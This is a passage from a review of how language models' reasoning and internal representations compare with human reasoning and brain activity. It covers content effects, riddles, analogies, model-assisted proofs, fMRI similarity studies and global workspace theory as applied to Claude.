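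The first conclusion needs a better control. Content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers than abstract ones, and removing an early head can disrupt more of the later computation. Removing heads chosen at random from the whole model had an intermediate effect, as expected if depth explained part of the result. Removing the content-sensitive heads also reduced the model's accuracy more, so some of the lost likeness may come from general damage. Comparing them with random heads from the same layers would help separate these explanations.

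Inferring how people reason from how models do is weaker still, because nobody intervened on the people. In Lake and Baroni's study, a neural network and a symbolic program with added biases predicted human answers about equally well, so similar answers do not establish a similar mechanism. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, and may learn people's typical judgements without the process behind them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of addition, although its attribution graph showed a different method.

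Studdiford and Lupyan found abstract heads in the models and point out that people can step back and notice their own mistakes, so they do not claim that either people or models lack abstract knowledge. But their results undermine the common argument that a model cannot really be reasoning if its answers change with irrelevant details, because the same argument would imply that people aren't reasoning either.

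### Content effects in logic

Psychologists have long known that people judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion. The made-up argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. "All cats are animals. Dogs are animals. Therefore dogs are cats" has the same form but a false conclusion. Someone who accepts the first argument but rejects the second shows a content effect.

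Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models have similar biases on arguments like these and on the Wason selection task, a well-known puzzle about testing an "if" rule. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews this and later work. In one study, models tended to accept believable conclusions as valid whether or not they followed from the premises. Another study found similar effects for several other rules of inference.

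Kim and colleagues looked for a mechanism in 2025. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), they found that models learn ways of reasoning that are independent of content, but that these are entangled with knowledge of the world. Yang and colleagues saw something similar in Llama3-70B, where the variables A and B still carried traces of particular words. The 2026 paper describes a system that gets round this problem by translating each argument into logical formulas and leaving the judgement to a conventional theorem prover, which doesn't use knowledge of the world.

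*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes mistakes that people usually avoid from biases that models share with people, and lists content effects among the shared biases. Its evidence for content effects is the 2024 paper, so it does not show how strong these effects are in current models. GPT-5.2's result on the everyday stories suggests that newer models may be less prone to such errors, but those stories did not test formal logic.

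### Riddles with the trick removed

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that Sunday is the name of his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 such riddles to remove the trick. In the altered version of this one, the cowboy rides out on Monday, so both days can be read literally. They gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 100 people, each of whom answered six items.

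| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

People and models had almost the same overall scores, but the models did better on the genuine riddles and people did better on the altered ones. On altered riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors came from looking for a trick. People's errors on genuine riddles were more mixed, and 57.6% came from taking the riddle literally.

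Memory explains part of the difference. When the researchers gave the models the first 40% of each genuine riddle, some models could continue up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better the models had memorised a riddle, the more often they solved it, and the more often they got its altered version wrong. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the genuine riddles tested recall in the models much more than in people.

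All nine models answered without extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell least on the altered riddles, but still significantly. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used a similar test, with famous puzzles changed to make them trivial, and included reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reasoning models did better than the others, but still gave the solution to the original puzzle about a fifth of the time. All the models improved when the researchers put the same trivial problem in a different setting, so the familiar wording had misled them.

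Reasoning therefore reduced the problem in 2025 but did not remove it. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026 with reasoning turned on, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains.

### Analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet

If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what does "i j k l" become? Most people answer "i j k m". In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did as well as people, or better, on several kinds of analogy, including this one. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that the model might have been reciting training data, and tested it with a rearranged alphabet. One such alphabet begins

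x y l k w b f z t n j

If "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", then "f z t n" should become "f z t j". The rule is the same as before, but the order of the letters is new.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave problems of this kind to people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On simple problems, the models' accuracy fell sharply when the alphabet was changed, while people's stayed high. On more complex problems, people and models both did badly, even with the normal alphabet. They also used puzzles in which the solver fills a blank in a grid of digits. Moving the blank from its usual corner greatly reduced the models' accuracy but did not affect people's.

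Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to the earliest of these criticisms in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attributing the models' errors to poor counting. Problems in an unfamiliar alphabet require working out each letter's position, which models of the time did badly. GPT-4 did worse than people on its own, but about as well as people when it could write and run code to find the positions. About 46% of its errors followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

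Lewis and Mitchell partly addressed this by asking the models only for the letter before or after a given one in an invented alphabet. The models were usually right. But a full problem needs several such steps, and some of the problems Webb and colleagues used involve moving two places at a time. The results are consistent with a weakness at counting and also with a weakness at applying a rule to new material.

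GPT-4's difficulty no longer holds for the best models. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, repeated the test from Webb and colleagues on five newer models:

| Model | Letters one place apart | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
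| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People scored 51.5% on the two-place problems in the earlier study, so four of the five models did better than people and GLM-5.3 did worse. Long and colleagues do not mention giving the models a code tool. If GPT-5.4 had none, it can handle both the positions and the rule without one. Every problem uses the same rearranged alphabet, which researchers had put online by 2024, so later models may have trained on it. Using a new alphabet for each problem would rule this out.

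### What new proofs show about novelty

All these tests use problems with known answers, so a critic can always suspect that a model had seen something similar. Open problems in mathematics avoid this difficulty because no training text could have contained a correct solution.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Earlier that year, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points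 in a plane (*OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, The Decoder, 2026).

These results refute the claim that models can only repeat combinations from their training data. They do not refute the weaker claim that models only recombine steps they have learned. But any Lean proof, whether a person or a machine found it, combines steps permitted by a fixed set of rules, so if recombining steps counts against a model's originality, it counts against a mathematician's too. The model's complete argument was new, but parts of it may closely resemble published ones, so it is still unclear how far the model went beyond known methods.

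The proofs are much weaker evidence of how the model reasoned. Lean checks the finished argument, not how the model found it. A system that made a huge number of attempts and discarded the failures could produce the same file as one that saw the main idea early. The file also doesn't show how much of the work took place in written reasoning and how much in the network's internal activity. Alpöge also guided the approach, although he says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. A few famous successes do not show how often models fail on open problems, or whether they fail on the same ones as mathematicians.

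By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable model had helped to find a counterexample in three or more dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Terence Tao (2026) observes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it is very quick to check but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Something must therefore have narrowed the search, but the counterexample does not show whether that was an abstract understanding of the problem, patterns learned from other mathematics or the people working with the model.

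## Comparisons with the human brain

Similar answers can come from different processes, so researchers also compare models with recordings of brain activity. Many of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels, each containing many thousands of neurons. More oxygen-rich blood flows to active neurons, so the signal shows roughly where the brain is active, with a delay of a few seconds.

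### Two ways to measure similarity

The first method predicts brain activity from a model's activity. People read or listen to text in a scanner, and the researchers run a model on the same text. For each voxel, they fit the formula

ŷ = w · x + b

where x is the model's activation vector for a piece of text and ŷ is the voxel's predicted response. They choose w and b using part of the text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to the rest. In a study of 102 people, *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* found that the middle layers of language models gave the best predictions.

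The method resembles a probe and has a similar weakness. If a voxel responds more strongly to long words and one entry in the model's vector also tracks word length, the prediction will succeed even when the brain and the model have nothing else in common.

In the second method, representational similarity analysis, researchers calculate how similar the brain's responses are for every pair of sentences, do the same for the model, and correlate the two lists. If the brain responds similarly to sentences A and B but the model groups A with C, the correlation will be low or negative. The method does not match voxels to activations, and it also works for models that represent sentences as diagrams instead of vectors.

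*Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2026) reviews several reasons to interpret high prediction scores cautiously. (James Fodor is not the Jerry Fodor who wrote with Pylyshyn.) In some studies, even untrained transformers predicted brain activity well. In others, shuffling the words in each sentence lowered the scores only modestly. One analysis with better controls found that fixed word vectors and the rate at which words appeared accounted for most of what transformers could predict.

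The match between language models and the brain may not depend on language processing. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) used brain scans of people who saw the same concepts as sentences, pictures and clouds of related words. Models were better at predicting activity in the parts of the brain that responded consistently to a concept in all three formats. This held even in a region involved in vision but not in language.

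*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) examined the match between language models and the brain in Mandarin, English and French, and describes its cause as uncertain. One possible cause is that both systems predict upcoming words, and another is that both compress information. If either is the cause, a measure of it should rise and fall across the model's layers along with the strength of the match.

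The evidence for a shared computation would be stronger if removing that computation from the model made the model's activity predict brain activity less well. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) lists this test among its requirements, along with comparisons with matched controls and with how well one person's brain activity matches another's.

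### The same words in different roles

Most comparisons use ordinary stories, in which sentences with different meanings also use different words. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki instead wrote 108 sentences in six groups of 18, and the sentences within each group share many words. One group is based on "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants add details or replace a word, for example "brought" with "sold". Others swap the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

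The researchers scanned 39 native English speakers and analysed the data from 30. They excluded seven people who did badly on comprehension questions and two who moved too much. Most participants read every sentence four times. The researchers then compared activity in the brain's language network with four kinds of model:

| Model | How it represents a sentence | Correlation with the brain, pairs within a group |
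|---|---|---|
| Word average | The average of fixed word vectors, ignoring word order | −0.204 |
| Transformers | One vector per sentence (average result for five models) | −0.045 |
| Graph | A diagram of who did what to whom | 0.047 |
| Hybrid | A separate word average for each role, such as agent or object | 0.070 |

Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every model had a positive correlation and the differences between models were fairly small, because vocabulary alone distinguishes most of the sentences. The table covers only the 918 pairs within groups. The word average has a negative correlation there because it represents sentences with swapped roles as very similar, while brain responses to them were relatively different. The transformers also represented these sentences as too similar, but to a lesser degree.

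The best model works somewhat like Smolensky's scheme of roles and fillers. GPT-4 labels the role of each part of the sentence, and the program then compares agents with agents, objects with objects and so on.

The result does not mean that transformers lose track of who did what. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate how similar the sentences within a group were, its ratings had a correlation of 0.838 with those of 502 people, higher than any other method achieved. A network can also represent roles perfectly without this having much effect on similarity. In Smolensky's scheme, suppose that all the vectors have length 1 and the two fillers are perpendicular. The cosine similarity between a sentence and its swapped version is then the same as the similarity between the two role vectors:

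cos(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂, f₂ ⊗ r₁ + f₁ ⊗ r₂) = r₁ · r₂

If this value is 0.9, the two sentences look almost identical in a similarity analysis, but unbinding recovers each filler exactly. The finding therefore concerns how a network arranges its information, rather than whether the information is present. Fodor and colleagues draw the same distinction, concluding that transformers represent roles, but not in the way the brain does.

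Even the best correlations were small, and reviewers of an earlier version, *When word order matters*, raised other problems. The graph model matched the visual cortex better than it matched the language areas, so part of its success might come from how the sentences looked. Changing the similarity measure could turn a positive correlation negative for the same kind of graph. Across all the sentence pairs, an early layer of Llama 3 matched the brain best. The researchers responded by controlling for activity in the visual cortex, which removed the transformers' advantage across all pairs but did not change the ranking of the four main models within groups.

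More puzzlingly, people's own ratings of how similar sentences were in meaning had almost no correlation with the brain data for pairs within a group. The raters were not the people who were scanned, and they compared sentences side by side, which may have drawn their attention to the wording. Still, this mismatch makes it less certain that the brain patterns reflect meaning. The study also tested only fairly old or small models, such as the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

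### How brains reuse what they have learned

Other researchers look for reusable parts in the brain without using a language model. In *Neural Mechanism of Compositional Generalization*, Liang, Klein-Flugge and Summerfield (2025) asked participants to find treasure on a map from a coloured shape. One feature, such as the shape, gave the treasure's horizontal position and the other gave its vertical position, but nobody told the participants this. They trained on some combinations of colour and shape, then had to locate the treasure for the rest without feedback. This is much like naming a blue triangle after learning about blue circles and red triangles.

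Of the 56 participants, 41 generalised to the new combinations and 15 did not. The researchers scanned them during the task and analysed the brain activity of those who succeeded:

- **The hippocampus** kept the individual colours and shapes distinct, but represented progress along the two axes in parallel directions. Moving from left to right thus had something in common with moving from top to bottom, or from bottom to top in some people.
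- **The ventromedial prefrontal cortex**, behind the forehead, represented new combinations approximately as sums. The pattern for a cyan crab resembled the pattern for cyan plus the pattern for crab.
- **The superior parietal gyrus**, near the top of the brain, arranged the new combinations by their positions on the map.

The sums are the closest parallel to language model features, which are also added together in the residual stream. But the analysis covers only the people who generalised. It does not show that the others lacked these patterns, or that the patterns caused the correct answers.

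Recordings from individual neurons give a more detailed picture. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, trained two monkeys on three tasks in which they looked towards a target to classify a picture:

| Task | What the monkey judged | Where it looked |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Upper left or lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Upper right or lower left |
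| C1 | Colour | Upper left or lower right |

Task C1 combines the colour judgement from C2 with the eye movements from S1. In the lateral prefrontal cortex, a classifier trained to decode colour during C2 also worked during C1, although the eye movements were different. A classifier trained to decode eye movement direction during S1 also worked during C1. On individual C1 trials, the shared colour signal predicted the later movement signal.

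Tafazoli and colleagues found shared movement codes in all five brain regions they recorded, but the shared colour code was weaker or absent outside the prefrontal cortex. The monkeys had practised all three tasks, so the experiment shows that they reused codes across familiar tasks, but it does not show that they could solve a new combination. Decoding also cannot show that the monkeys relied on the shared codes. In Claude, researchers could test for this kind of reliance by replacing the features for Texas with those for California, which changed the answer.

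In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) recorded the activity of 4,917 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, while 25 patients looked at ten pictures from each of ten categories. Classifiers trained to recognise the categories from this activity also worked for pictures left out of the training. This shows that the neurons responded similarly to members of a category, though the patients had known categories of this sort long before the experiment.

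The hippocampus can also represent several things with the same neurons. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, people chased two prey in a virtual world while avoiding a predator. The same neurons tracked the positions of the player, the prey and the predator, using a different set of directions in neural activity for each, and simple transformations related these sets. The paper suggests that a calculation learned for one character, such as working out its distance, could therefore work for another.

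Some codes in the frontal cortex are even more abstract. *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex* reports a study of people who had learned how objects were connected in two separate networks. The brain usually responds less to something similar to what came just before. When an object from one network followed an object from the other, the response in the medial prefrontal cortex depended on how close their positions in the two networks were, even though the objects were different.

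### Global workspace theory

These studies describe how the brain stores reusable information, but not how the right information reaches the processes that need it. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, offers an explanation. According to the theory, many specialised processes, such as recognising faces, parsing sentences and keeping balance, work in parallel and mostly without awareness. At any moment, a few of their results enter a shared workspace, which broadcasts them to all the processes. A person can then talk about this information, keep it in mind and use it for whatever task is at hand.

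Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version of the theory in which neurons with long connections, especially in the frontal and parietal cortex, form the workspace. In their view, being conscious of something simply means that it has entered the workspace. They expect entry to be all-or-nothing. When a faint image becomes just strong enough to notice, activity suddenly spreads across the brain after about a quarter of a second and sustains itself. They call this ignition. A slightly weaker image causes only a brief local response. The workspace can also hold only a little at once, which is why people concentrating on one thing can fail to notice someone in a gorilla costume.

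### The workspace and the J-space

Anthropic's researchers had global workspace theory in mind when they looked for the J-space in Claude. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see three main similarities: the model can report what is in the J-space, the J-space holds only a small part of the model's information, and many different operations can use the same content. They find it striking that this arrangement developed in training without anyone building it in.

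Reportability is the least informative of these similarities because the J-lens selects for it. The evidence for wide reuse is strong only for countries.

Dehaene and Naccache also suggested new tests. In one kind of experiment, people and animals learn that a signal precedes an event such as a puff of air. This learning seems to require awareness only if there is a gap between the signal and the event. For a similar test of Claude, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey proposed sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that "violin" always leads to "river", with a varying number of other words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when there was no gap.

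Evidence for ignition is incomplete. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors for two countries, A and B:

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

They raised α gradually from 0 to 1 and recorded the activity at each layer. In early layers, the activity moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about the start of the J-space layers, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This resembles ignition, but the model's activity as a whole switched almost as sharply as the J-space. The abrupt change may therefore be a general property of the middle layers rather than a sign of entry to a workspace.

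The brain also sustains the contents of its workspace through loops of connections between regions. A standard transformer has no such loops within a single pass. Dehaene and Naccache accept that successive layers can serve some of the same function, and that the model can continue a line of thought by writing words and reading them back. Looped transformers such as GPT-6 Astra reduce the difference, but their activity does not continue without input.

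Unlike humans, Claude also has no lasting episodic memory, which is one reason Dehaene and Naccache think it probably lacks any sense of being the same self over time.

### Comparing capacity

Most estimates put the capacity of human working memory at three or four items. The figure for Claude's J-space could be about 25 active word directions, about six unrelated words from a list, or the one or two of those words in a single layer. It is unclear which number to compare with the human figure, because the researchers counted a word as present if it was among the lens's top 25 in any J-space layer, while psychologists count what people can remember.

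The limits also have different consequences. When a list changed from animals to colours, the animals dropped out of the J-space within a few words, but the model could still retrieve them through attention. Claude resembles people more closely when tasks compete. It could hold two concepts at once but had difficulty doing a multi-step calculation internally while thinking of something else. People often have similar trouble with two demanding tasks, although the effect in Claude was moderate.

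### Disagreement among the commentators

In the collection of expert commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Patrick Butlin and colleagues are more cautious. They distinguish three claims:

1. The model has some representations that it can report and reason with flexibly.
2. These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms and an influence on what enters next.
3. The stream works like the workspace in the theory, connecting specialised modules and broadcasting to all of them.

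Butlin and colleagues consider the evidence for the first claim strong and the evidence for the second suggestive but inconclusive, because the model might, for example, use separate mechanisms to make some representations available for arithmetic and others for creative writing. The third claim requires separate modules, and Gurnee and colleagues accept that they have no evidence of these in Claude. Butlin and colleagues also doubt the capacity estimates, because the J-lens can miss concepts that have no single-token name. They add that the theory's account of modules and broadcasting is contested even for the human brain, so a close match would not settle how either system works.

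Neel Nanda takes no strong position on whether the model's store of intermediate results is like a global workspace. He notes that global workspace theory led to useful predictions about the J-space, but warns that it is easy to read too much into similarities found afterwards.

The commentators also differ on consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache think consciousness consists largely of making information widely available, and that the rest is the ability to monitor oneself. Butlin and colleagues see the results as significant evidence, but remain highly uncertain whether Claude has any subjective experience. A system could make information available for reasoning and report without feeling anything, and a workspace might produce experience only when combined with other features of the brain, such as its connection to a living body.
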